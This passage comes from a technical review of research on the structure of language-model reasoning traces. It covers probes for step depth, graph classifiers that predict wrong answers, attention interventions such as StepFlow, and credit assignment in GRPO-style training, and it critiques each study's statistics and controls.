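The signal was weaker in 400 traces on GSM8K word problems, where a language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the best correlations on correctly answered problems were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Position matters here too, since later steps tend to be deeper. The chat model, whose graphs were shorter and closer to chains, had a slightly higher correlation for depth (0.52) and a slightly lower one for distance (0.26).

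*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) controls for position, although it probes for the type of each step. In Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked a step of a given type above a step of another type about 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that used only the step's wording and 72% for one that used only its position. The activations evidently contain information about a step's type beyond its wording and position. One of the eight types is splitting a problem into parts, but the labels don't show which later steps belong to which part, so the study doesn't reveal a hierarchy.

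### Does the model use what a probe can read?

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes as testing whether activations represent some information, regardless of whether the model uses it. A probe could therefore detect a step's depth even if the model doesn't use depth, because depth may correlate with another property that the model does use.

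Dawes and colleagues tested for use by removing the directions that their probes had found. If P x is the part of the activations that lies along those directions, the model continues with

x′ = x − P x

Removing six directions, five for distance and one for depth, from layer 31 of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lowered its accuracy on tasks it had previously solved. The drop was about as large as the one from removing the six directions in which activations varied most across the whole trace. Removing the six directions in which the activations for the tree's nodes varied most lowered accuracy further.

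This is only weak evidence that the model uses the hierarchy. The probes were limited to the ten directions in which the node activations varied most, which contain about 90% of the variation in most layers. Removing six dimensions from that space would probably harm the model whatever they represented. Removing six random directions from the full activation space is too weak a control, because those directions contain very little of the variation. A fairer control would remove six random directions from the same ten-dimensional space.

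On GSM8K, removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for random directions. That is 20 lost answers against 10, out of about 364. Removing both the distance and depth directions lost only 16, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. The effect was much larger for the chat model, at 33.77 points against 6.23 for random directions. Dawes and colleagues attribute this to a more fragile computation, not to a stronger hierarchy, and acknowledge that their tests don't rule out other explanations for the drop in accuracy.

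Zhong and colleagues tried to strengthen the structure instead of removing it. They took 121 problems that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly and kept the first 384 tokens of each trace. They slightly adjusted the activations for the statements in that text to move the probes' readings towards the correct graph, then had the model continue each trace three times. Correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363, and to 73 when they repeated the adjustment at two later points. On problems the model had originally answered correctly, the total stayed close to 332 out of 363.

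The improvement shows that changes along these directions can affect the answer. But the adjustment came from the correct proof, so it may have given the model information that the model had not derived itself. The experiment also compared the adjustment only with no adjustment, so a random adjustment of the same size might have corrected some answers too.

Swapping activations, as Brinkmann and colleagues did, would be a more specific test. A researcher could change only the part of the activations for "Fiona is smart" that indicates its depth, so that it matches that of a statement at another level. If the model then used "Fiona is smart" as though it came earlier or later in the proof, that would be good evidence that the model relies on depth.

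## Does the shape of a trace show whether its answer is right?

A graph that predicted wrong answers would be useful even if nobody understood the computation behind it. But it is only worth building if it predicts them better than the length of the trace, which is already a fair predictor. For example, on hard MATH problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is less accurate when its traces are longer.

### Tree shape compared with trace length

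Jiang and colleagues tested both predictors on five reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For each model and set of questions, they collected about 1,000 traces with right answers and 1,000 with wrong ones, so guessing would be correct half the time. One classifier received only the trace's length, and the other received its LCoT2Tree tree, which places each part of the trace according to an outline of the solution.

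The second classifier was a graph neural network. It starts with a few numbers that describe each node, repeatedly updates them using those of neighbouring nodes, and then averages over all the nodes to make a prediction. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Length only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| GPQA | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.6% | 81.6% |
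| MMLU-Pro | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The tree helped most on MMLU-Pro, where length was least informative, and hardly at all on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. But the improvement may not all come from shape. The graph network also had the trace's length, from a running token count, and it could learn more complicated rules than the length classifier, which could learn only whether longer traces are more or less likely to be wrong.

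The tree might also reveal which problem the model was solving. The data included 16 answers to each of 167 LiveCodeBench problems, and Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the answers to a problem together in either the training or the test data. If they didn't, a classifier that recognised a problem from its tree could predict the result from how often the model had solved that problem in the training data.

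### Predicting from the graph without the text

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested structure more strictly by removing the text. Its method, CoT2Graph, splits a trace into steps at words such as "However" and "Therefore". For every pair of steps, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then decides whether the earlier step contributes to the later one, labels the link (as an inference or background information, for example) and rates its strength. Its labels matched the majority vote of two people and another language model on 85.3% of 95 sampled pairs.

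The classifier receives each step's position, how many arrows enter it and how many leave it, and the arrows' types and strengths, but none of the words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on GPQA science questions. MiMo-7B-RL is a reasoning model from Xiaomi.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
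| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

CoT2Graph did best for all three models. Some of these figures may be close to what always predicting the more common outcome would achieve, because Banfi and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in the training data but apparently not in the test data. They also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. A coin toss would score about 50 or slightly less on this measure, and CoT2Graph scored 62.0, 58.2 and 51.5 on the three models. When trained on one model's traces and tested on another's, it scored between 45.8 and 60.7.

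Much of the useful information also seems to lie in individual steps and arrows rather than in how they fit together. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a simpler classifier that pooled the same numbers but ignored which steps connect to which reached 68.4%. The full classifier, which used those connections, scored 2.1 percentage points higher, but accuracy varied across test splits with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for the full classifier and 4.1 for the simpler one. Hiding only the "inference" label lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, while hiding all the labels lowered it by 4.4, which also suggests that small differences here are unreliable.

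The classifier doesn't measure path depth. It updates each node twice, so information travels along at most two arrows, and none of its inputs gives the length of the longest path through the graph. So its success isn't evidence that deep reasoning works better or worse than shallow reasoning.

A related classifier that used the graph identified only 7.9% of wrong steps and 7.0% of partly wrong ones, but 66.5% of redundant ones. This makes sense because a correct step, such as 36 + 20 = 56, and a wrong one, such as 36 + 20 = 58, can have exactly the same arrows, while a step that repeats earlier work has a different relation to the steps around it.

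### Predicting whether code is right

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, predicted whether DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's answers to programming tasks were correct. They used language models to turn each trace into a "thought tree", in which each segment continues, contrasts with or rephrases an earlier one. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, then predicted correctness from the thought tree's depth and branching and the trace's length, vocabulary and types of step.

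Fang and colleagues also made harder problems by feeding the output of one program into another. They trained the classifier only on single programs and tested it on combinations of two or three. In CRUXEval, the model predicts what a short Python function returns, and in SAFIM it fills in a missing block of code.

The classifier's best accuracy was 89%, but accuracy is only meaningful relative to a baseline. If a model solves 94% of problems, always predicting success is right 94% of the time. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from each model's overall success rate.

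| Task | DeepSeek-R1: common outcome | DeepSeek-R1: classifier | QwQ-32B: common outcome | QwQ-32B: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, 1 function | 94% | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| CRUXEval, 2 functions | 79% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| CRUXEval, 3 functions | 79% | 73% | 72% | 74% |
| SAFIM, 1 program | 69% | 79% | 51% | 79% |
| SAFIM, 2 programs | 83% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| SAFIM, 3 programs | 84% | 81% | 91% | 71% |

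The classifier clearly helps on single SAFIM programs, especially for QwQ-32B, which solves about half of them. Elsewhere it does little better than the constant guess, and often worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair for combined programs, because the constant guess is based on how often the model solves them, while the classifier was trained only on single programs. But accuracy can mislead even without that problem. When Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on all three levels, it reached 94% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on single CRUXEval functions but caught none of the wrong answers (an F1 score of 0).

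How much the trees contributed is also unclear. The classifier used 10 tree features and 44 others, and length was among the most important for SAFIM. Fang and colleagues report that leaving out the tree features noticeably lowered accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on SAFIM, but they don't describe a similar loss for every task and model.

### Which shapes go with wrong answers?

To find out which parts of a tree the classifier relied on, Jiang and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a tool that looks for the smallest part of a graph that preserves the classifier's prediction. They describe four patterns in traces with wrong answers:

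- Over-branching: many new attempts or checks start from the same point.
- Step redundancy: the model writes many thoughts about a single step of the solution.
- Direct reasoning: the trace goes straight from an early step to a much later one with hardly any branching.
- Skipped thinking: the trace jumps over several steps of the solution.

Both too much and too little branching are therefore associated with failure, so a simple count of branches would miss part of the relationship. Jiang and colleagues counted these patterns in 100 wrong answers from three tasks, but they don't give matching counts for right answers, which would show whether the patterns are more common when the model fails.

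In the programming study, traces with more segments and more nodes were more likely to be wrong. When the task was translating code between languages, traces with deep trees were more likely to be right than traces with many branches. Segments that analysed the code were associated with correct answers when the task was to predict a function's output, but with wrong ones when the task was translation. Fang and colleagues suggest that in translation the model kept describing the original program when it should have been writing the new one.

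Banfi and colleagues also used GNNExplainer to find which steps their classifier relied on. When it correctly predicted that an answer was right, it relied most on the first 20% to 25% of the steps, which mostly set out the problem and planned the solution. When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, it relied more on steps in the middle, especially those where many earlier lines of reasoning came together. They call these overloaded merges "synthesis sinks".

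Part of this pattern comes from the steps' positions in the trace. Because the annotated arrows run forward, the first step can have arrows to every later step but none coming in. Early steps will tend to look like plans that feed many later steps, and later steps like merges, whatever they contain. Banfi and colleagues point out that the explanations concern the classifier, not the language model that wrote the trace.

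### Does shape cause failure, or does difficulty cause both?

A hard problem can make a model try more approaches and also make it more likely to fail. Traces with wrong answers would then have more branches even if branching did no harm, and stopping the model from branching could make it less accurate.

Comparing several traces for the same question holds difficulty fixed. Banfi and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer MMLU-Pro questions five times each, and used CoT2Graph to choose one of the five answers. Choosing at random would get 43.2% of the questions right, and choosing a right answer whenever there was one would get 68.3%. CoT2Graph got 54.5%, almost halfway between the two. It beat the best method that did not use the graph by 2.9 points, and adding a measure of the model's uncertainty raised its accuracy to 56.1%.

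Comparing traces for the same problem gives better evidence than the earlier comparisons that shape contains information beyond the difficulty of the question. Shape isn't necessarily more useful than counting answers, though. Jiang and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer difficult MATH problems ten times each. Choosing the trace with the highest tree score gave the right answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the shortest trace and 80.4% for the most common answer. Weighting the votes by their tree scores raised the accuracy of voting to 82.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 problems, so that improvement may amount to two problems. For QwQ-32B, the weighting made no difference.

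Even among traces for one question, mistakes can cause branching, rather than branching causing mistakes. In the trace about the base-16 number, the model's early answer of 20 conflicted with its later calculation, which led it to write a long series of checks. Those checks would appear as many branches in a tree of the trace.

Fang and colleagues asked the model to retry when they already knew its answer was wrong and the shape of its trace was unusual in at least one way. On CRUXEval, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 answers about single functions, but only 11 of 51 about two functions and 10 of 66 about three. Some retries would succeed by luck, and the researchers didn't compare these results with an ordinary second attempt. A more direct test would be to copy a partly written trace many times, add a new attempt at a random point in half the copies, and compare the final answers.

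### Why most wrong steps do no harm

Wrong steps poorly predict wrong answers because the final answer doesn't depend on many of them. Lee and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash judge the reasoning steps in their ReasoningFlow graphs, then followed the arrows from each wrong step to see whether they led to the final answer. The table gives their results for reasoning models, with invented examples from the egg problem.

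| What happens to the wrong step | Share of wrong steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It never connects to the final answer | 79.6% | The model writes 3 × 10 = 30, then abandons it and starts again |
| It connects to a right answer | 6.0% | The model writes 36 + 20 = 58, then 58 − 5 = 51 |
| It connects to a wrong answer | 14.4% | The model writes 36 + 20 = 58, then 58 − 5 = 53 |

Most of the harmless errors therefore occur in lines of reasoning that the model abandons. A method that rejects every trace containing an error would also reject many right answers. These figures also help explain how Banfi and colleagues' graphs could give some information about whether the final answer was right but almost none about which steps were wrong.

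The exact shares are uncertain because a language model drew the arrows. One missing arrow on the path to the answer could make a harmful error look unused, and a false arrow could make an unused error look harmful. The shares also depend on which model does the annotating, as the second annotation of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces showed.

Knowing how often correct steps connect to the answer would help in interpreting the 79.6%. If most of them don't connect either, the figure is better evidence of how much of a trace goes unused than of how models handle errors.

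### Checks during the reasoning

Some wrong steps do no harm because the model corrects them soon afterwards. Lee and colleagues distinguish local checks, which the model makes while working through a problem, from checks of a finished solution. In one trace, a model adds up the weight of a chemical group as 31, recalculates it as 45 and continues with the new figure. Local checks occurred 19.1 times per trace, and checks of the final answer 6.1 times. According to earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite, checks of the final answer mostly end by repeating it, whether or not it is right.

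When a local check explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of their replacements. Of the replacements, 20% contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. These results cover only explicit corrections, so they don't show how often a model checks a wrong step and accepts it.

The 64% is surprisingly high for statements that the model went on to correct. If 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements were correct, at least 48% of the corrections replaced one correct step with another. This may be because the judge received only the earlier steps linked to the one it was judging, so it could accept two conflicting statements if each followed from its own premises. The model may also have changed some statements that were already right.

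The model's comments on its own work also help show which steps are correct. On AIME and GPQA questions, 78.1% of the steps it commented on positively were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it rejected or doubted. A phrase like "That seems low" is therefore some evidence of a mistake.

These results make over-branching harder to interpret, because a trace with twenty branches may contain either twenty failed attempts or a few failures and many successful repairs.

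### When should more steps reduce error?

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) is a theoretical paper that treats answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices that narrows them down. These choices form a tree, whose degree is the number of options at each choice. The degree includes options the model doesn't write out, so a trace with no visible branching can still be one path through a tree of high degree.

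They argue that the chance of a wrong choice among m options is at most proportional to

m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. More options raise the error in two ways. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new input is typically further from the nearest relevant one. The options are also packed more closely together, so the model's prediction has to change more abruptly between them. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d).

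A model that makes n choices, each among m options, can reach N = mⁿ answers. If the risks at each step add up, the total risk is proportional to n × m^(2/d), compared with N^(2/d) for answering in one step. The table compares several ways to choose among 4,096 answers when d is 3.

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
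| 6 | 4 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 19.0 |

Splitting one huge choice into smaller ones helps a great deal at first. Eventually the choices are so easy that making them smaller saves less than the extra steps cost. To find the best degree, we can write n as ln N / ln m and minimise m^(2/d) / ln m, which gives

m = e^(d/2)

The threshold degree is about 4.5 when d is 3. Above it, adding steps reduces the error until the choices reach the best size, while below it, adding steps increases the error. Very small problems don't benefit from more steps. For example, with four possible answers, the relative error is 2.5 when choosing at once and 3.2 when making two choices between two options.

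The derivation makes the strong assumptions that every question has one right answer, that the training data covers all the options equally, and that each option occupies a single connected region of inputs. It also assumes that no two routes lead to the same answer, which rules out a model reaching 51 eggs by two methods. The calculation adds up the errors from every step without allowing for corrections, whereas Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps did not carry through to the answer. Finally, it compares upper limits on error, and the actual errors could rank differently.

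Nadgir and colleagues tested the formula for a single choice on a photo classifier. Error rose with the number of categories roughly as predicted when the categories grouped similar things, but not when the groups were random. The rate of increase implied that d was 6.45, while an earlier study had estimated 15 ± 5. The best degree grows exponentially with d, from about 25 options at 6.45 to about 1,800 at 15, so developers can't yet use the formula to decide how long a model should reason.

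In tests, Qwen3-32B was much less uncertain about the next token of a written solution to a word problem than about an answer it had to give immediately. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any account in which written steps make a problem easier.

### Training on chains and on graphs that merge

The theory treats every route through the tree as a chain, but some problems require a model to combine results from separate branches. In experiments with data structures, He and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on single operations, such as one insertion into a list, with reinforcement learning on whole exercises. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. They trained on exercises of length 5 to 10 and tested on exercises of length up to 30.

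Training on whole exercises generally improved performance on both whole exercises and single operations, but training on single operations transferred poorly to whole exercises. How poorly depended on the shape of the exercise:

- On chains that repeated one operation, it produced only small gains.
- On chains that mixed insertions and deletions, it helped little or not at all. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results.
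- On segment trees, the merging task where accuracy fell to nearly zero, the model still performed the single operations almost perfectly.

Accumulating errors explain part of the difference. If a model gets each operation wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, it will make at least one mistake in 45% of exercises with 30 operations. He and colleagues prove a more general limit, in which the risk of a mistake also grows if whole exercises contain situations that were rare in training. Merging creates such situations. The model may have to choose among several operations that are ready at once, and a later operation may need two results from distant parts of the text. Single-operation exercises never require that choice, so a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee success on whole exercises.

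Transfer from whole exercises to single operations is easier than the reverse because the first step of an exercise is a single operation. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that usually gets the whole exercise right must usually get the first step right.

The training method also mattered. On the mixed chains, a model trained to imitate worked solutions did well on exercises of familiar length but much worse on longer ones, where a model trained with reinforcement learning did better. Reinforcement learning on whole exercises helped only modestly with problems that needed new skills, such as working in several dimensions. In a small test on software tools, training on requests that needed one function call also transferred poorly to requests that needed several.

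He and colleagues chose models without heavy reasoning training and scored only their final answers, so the experiments don't show what the traces of failed exercises looked like. But they suggest another reason why Banfi and colleagues' overloaded merges might predict failure. A problem that requires many merges will produce traces with many merges and will also be harder to solve, so the merges would predict failure even if the model had organised its reasoning as well as the problem allowed.

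## Does changing a model's attention change its reasoning?

Attention could produce the structure of a trace, or it could follow a structure that other parts of the network determine. Researchers can test this by changing a model's attention and observing its reasoning. The change might affect accuracy, the dependencies between steps, or both. Most researchers have measured only accuracy, which can't settle the question because damaging almost any important part of a network makes its answers worse.

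### Switching off receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues switched off receiver heads, the attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved 10% to 90% of the time, and ran the model 16 times on each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in each layer. Matching the layers matters because this model's receiver heads are mostly in late layers, and switching off late heads might affect accuracy differently from switching off early ones.

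| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without matched heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. With 512 heads off, the 9.6-percentage-point gap was significant (p = .02). The gap stayed about the same when Bogdan and colleagues excluded runs that didn't reach an answer within 16,384 tokens.

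This supports only a modest special role for receiver heads. Removing 512 other heads caused a 26.8-point drop, so most of the 36.4-point drop from removing 512 receiver heads probably comes from losing more than a quarter of the model's heads, whatever their function. The main findings about receiver heads are also based on the 16 most selective ones, and many of the 512 are probably not very selective. The difference between removing receiver heads and removing other heads was significant only for the largest of the three sets, and *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* found no significant effect in Qwen3-14B.

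The experiment could also understate the role of receiver heads, for two reasons. Other heads may compensate when only a few are removed, and the comparison set had to include some of the 512 receiver heads because they made up more than half of the heads in some late layers.

Bogdan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so even a large gap would not show whether removing these heads changes the structure of the reasoning. For example, a head that concentrates on a few sentences might copy numbers from them. Without that head, the model could follow the same plan but get the arithmetic wrong.

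### Influence between steps in failed traces

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, looked for differences between right and wrong answers before they changed anything. Their measure, Step-Saliency, combines attention with its effect on the model's predictions. Let L(i) = −log p(i), where p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i. For each layer, they calculate

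influence(i, j) = average over heads of |w(i, j) × gradient of L(i) with respect to w(i, j)|

Suppose a layer has one head, which gives token A a weight of 0.5 and token B a weight of 0.1. If the gradients are 0.2 for A and 3 for B, their influences are 0.1 and 0.3. Xu and colleagues then scale the influences on each token so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging over all pairs of tokens in two reasoning steps gives one number for that pair of steps.

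This scaling prevents links to near-certain tokens from looking weak, which happens in Nikankin and colleagues' gradient graphs. But the formula ignores whether each influence is positive or negative, so a step that makes a later step less likely counts the same as one that supports it.

Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions from several open-weight models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. In the early layers, steps in successful traces drew on the question and on several earlier steps. In failed traces, influence narrowed to the current step and its immediate neighbours. Xu and colleagues call this narrowing "Shallow Lock-in", where "shallow" refers to early layers, not path depth.

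In later layers, the influence of the trace weakened for both right and wrong answers, but faster for wrong ones. The written answer then depended mostly on its own words and the last few steps of the trace. Xu and colleagues call this "Deep Decay". Both patterns concern link span more than path depth.

Step length could affect these results because the measure averages over tokens. If 80% of a step's influence falls on its own tokens, the average is 0.04 per token for a 20-token step but 0.02 for a 40-token step. A failed trace with many short steps, such as "Wait, no", would seem more locked in for this reason alone. But short steps should raise the score in every layer, whereas Xu and colleagues found that the score started higher in failed traces and then fell faster, so step length can't easily explain the whole pattern.

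It is less clear whether narrow attention causes errors or results from them. Narrow attention might keep a model from using an earlier result, or a model that has already made an error might write text that is less related to its earlier steps, which would narrow its attention.

### Repairing the flow of information

Xu and colleagues tested whether these patterns cause errors by trying to correct them while the model was generating text. Their method, StepFlow, has two parts and requires no training.

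The first part of StepFlow works in the earliest quarter of the layers. While the model writes its trace, StepFlow checks how much attention each head gives to the question. If the share is below a minimum, usually 0.15, StepFlow raises it to the minimum and lowers the share that goes to the trace by the same amount. For example, if a head gives 0.03 to the question, 0.92 to the trace and 0.05 to other text, StepFlow changes these shares to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. While the model writes its answer, StepFlow checks the share that goes to the trace instead, and if it is too low, moves attention from the answer to the trace.

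The second part works in the last quarter of the layers. At the start of each new step, it averages the value vectors from the previous step, multiplies the average by 0.06, and adds the result to the new step's first token. It doesn't change attention weights.

StepFlow improved accuracy for all six model settings on all six sets of questions. The table shows the results for AIME 2025, where some of the largest gains occurred. The middle column gives the best of five other methods, which included asking the model to plan first and forcing it to reason longer.

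| Model | Unchanged | Best other method | StepFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.2% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.2% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 54.9% | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B, low effort | 39.1% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B, medium effort | 62.0% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 40.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% |

Gains on easier problems were small, such as 0.3 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500. StepFlow takes roughly 30% to 37% more computation. Giving R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that much extra time to reason raised its average on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%.

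The uncertainty is probably larger than reported. For GPT-oss-20B at medium effort, Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4 points on either side of its AIME 2025 accuracy. Treating all 480 answers as independent would give about the same interval, but they aren't independent, because they are 16 attempts at each of 30 problems. Still, a gain in every comparison is unlikely to be luck.

StepFlow may not work by restoring links between distant steps. While the model writes its trace, StepFlow's first part reduces attention to every earlier step by the same proportion, so distant steps gain no attention relative to recent ones. The second part carries information only from one step to the next. StepFlow therefore strengthens links to the question and to the previous step, and any effect on longer links within the trace must be indirect.

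One of the published examples fits this account. On an AIME problem, the unchanged model correctly derived the term +36 sin θ but omitted it from the sum in the next step. With StepFlow, the model included the term and got the right answer, 540. Another example is less convincing. Both versions of the model derive a temperature ratio of 0.83, which is option C, but Xu and colleagues list option B, 0.75, as the correct answer and credit StepFlow with choosing it.

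Xu and colleagues also sorted the AIME errors that StepFlow corrected by type. In 72% of them, the model had lost an intermediate result or a premise, while only 10% to 14% were conceptual mistakes. One would expect this if StepFlow improves the flow of information. But they don't report how common each type was among all the errors, so these proportions may just reflect the mistakes these models usually make.

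The best evidence that steps matter comes from a test with random step boundaries. On GPQA, StepFlow normally raised GPT-oss-20B's score from 65.2% to 70.3%, but with random boundaries the score reached only 66.8%. The other two models also lost most of their gains. If the gains came simply from disturbing the network, they probably would not depend so much on where the steps begin.

Xu and colleagues describe the link between the patterns they diagnosed and the gains in accuracy as suggestive, not proved. Applying StepFlow to half of the layers at each end, instead of a quarter, reduced its benefit. They did not swap its two parts between early and late layers, which would show whether each part has to be in the layers where the diagnosis places it.

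### Linking rules to their names

StepFlow changes attention regardless of the problem's content. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* describes a more specific change, for logic problems with labeled rules. For example, "Rule14" might be "If something is round then it is red." The prompt includes two worked examples, which cite rules by their labels and keep a list of the facts derived so far.

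The intervention strengthens attention from each label to the words of its own rule and blocks attention from the label to the words of other rules. It applies to between 7% and 20% of the attention heads, mostly heads in which tokens attend to themselves and heads that help copy phrases. The table compares accuracy with and without the intervention for the same prompts.

| Model | ProofWriter (600 problems) | Logical Deduction (300 problems) | FOLIO (204 problems) |
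|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7% → 82.5% | 88.0% → 89.7% | 69.6% → 71.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 65.0% → 67.5% | 51.3% → 54.3% | 64.2% → 64.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 76.3% → 76.3% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 70.6% → 72.1% |

These gains are small. The largest on ProofWriter is 17 problems out of 600, and Qwen3-32B's gain on Logical Deduction is 5 out of 300. For the two 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ProofWriter and Logical Deduction also rose when the researchers applied the change to all heads, or to heads in which many tokens attend to the same earlier token. The benefit seems to depend more on linking labels to rules than on which heads make the link.

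The intervention is active only while the model reads the prompt, so it never directly changes attention within the trace. In the new problem, each label comes just before its rule and can't attend to it, because tokens can't attend to later text. The strengthened links can therefore act only within the worked examples, where labels reappear after the rules they name. The results show that changing how a model reads a prompt can improve its answers slightly, but not that attention organizes the trace.

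### Training on planning and anchor tokens

Attention can also guide training without anyone changing it directly. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in a group of four is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the other answers has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, whether it belongs to a crucial plan or a routine phrase.

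Li and colleagues used attention measures to select tokens and multiplied the advantage for those tokens by 1.5. One version selected introductory tokens, where the model attends further back, and another selected anchor tokens, which later text attends to. A combined version gave part of an anchor's bonus to its introductory token if the anchor depended mainly on nearby text. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, for answers of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

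| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B-Base, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B-Base, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B-Base, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 37.1% | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Random | 37.1% | 39.6% | 44.7% |
| Most uncertain | 37.2% | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Introductory | 38.6% | 41.3% | 47.2% |
| Anchor | 38.2% | 42.1% | 47.1% |
| Combined | 39.2% | 43.2% | 47.3% |

The gains were larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. Ordinary GRPO reached 52.6%, random extra credit 55.0% and the combined version 63.1%. The combined version also raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average on five sets of mathematics problems from 47.3% to 49.3%.

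The comparison with random tokens shows that larger updates alone don't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues also gave the extra credit to the 40% of tokens that scored lowest on their measures. With the combined version, Qwen3-8B-Base's average then fell to 32.5%, well below ordinary GRPO. So the attention measures seem to identify tokens that are useful to train on.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The combined version reached 43.2% when it favoured the top 40% of tokens, but only 40.2% to 40.7% with the top 20%, 60% or 80%. If anchors formed a natural group of about 40% of tokens, one would expect 20% or 60% to do nearly as well. The peak may partly reflect variation between training runs. Li and colleagues also compared these settings on the same problems they used to report their results.

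These results show that attention helps locate influential tokens, but it could do so whether it creates the structure or only reflects it. Li and colleagues likewise describe their measures only as signals for assigning credit, not as a complete account of reasoning. Their main results after training are all accuracies, which don't show whether the trained models planned more or wrote traces with different links.

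### Training on a graph of the text

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, assign credit through a dependency graph and don't use attention. For each answer the model writes during training, Claude Haiku 4.5 labels the links between steps by whether the later step needs the earlier one, gets useful context from it, or only repeats it.

RECAP starts with a credit of 1 at the final answer and passes it backwards. It divides each step's credit among the steps that step uses, giving less for context and none for repetition. In the egg problem, the subtraction gets 1, the addition gets 1, and the two multiplications get 0.5 each. An abandoned attempt such as 3 × 10 = 30 gets 0. FlowTracer does a similar calculation with attention weights.

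This rule might favour chains over branches. The answer depends on both multiplications, but each gets half the credit it would get in a chain. In a full binary tree with four leaves, each leaf gets a quarter.

A wrong step can also support everything after it, so RECAP adjusts the credit by how much each step raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer. The resulting score changes only part of the advantage. In most of the ablation tests, a step with no credit kept 70% of its usual advantage.

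Zhou and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RECAP with ordinary GRPO.

| Model and questions | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: RECAP | Tokens: GRPO | Tokens: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 74.2% | 641 | 524 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 1,405 | 1,098 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 1,347 | 1,513 |
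| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 25.4% | 30.8% | 4,432 | 4,659 |

For the reasoning model, RECAP gave more accurate but slightly longer answers than GRPO. Other methods with similar accuracy produced longer answers still.

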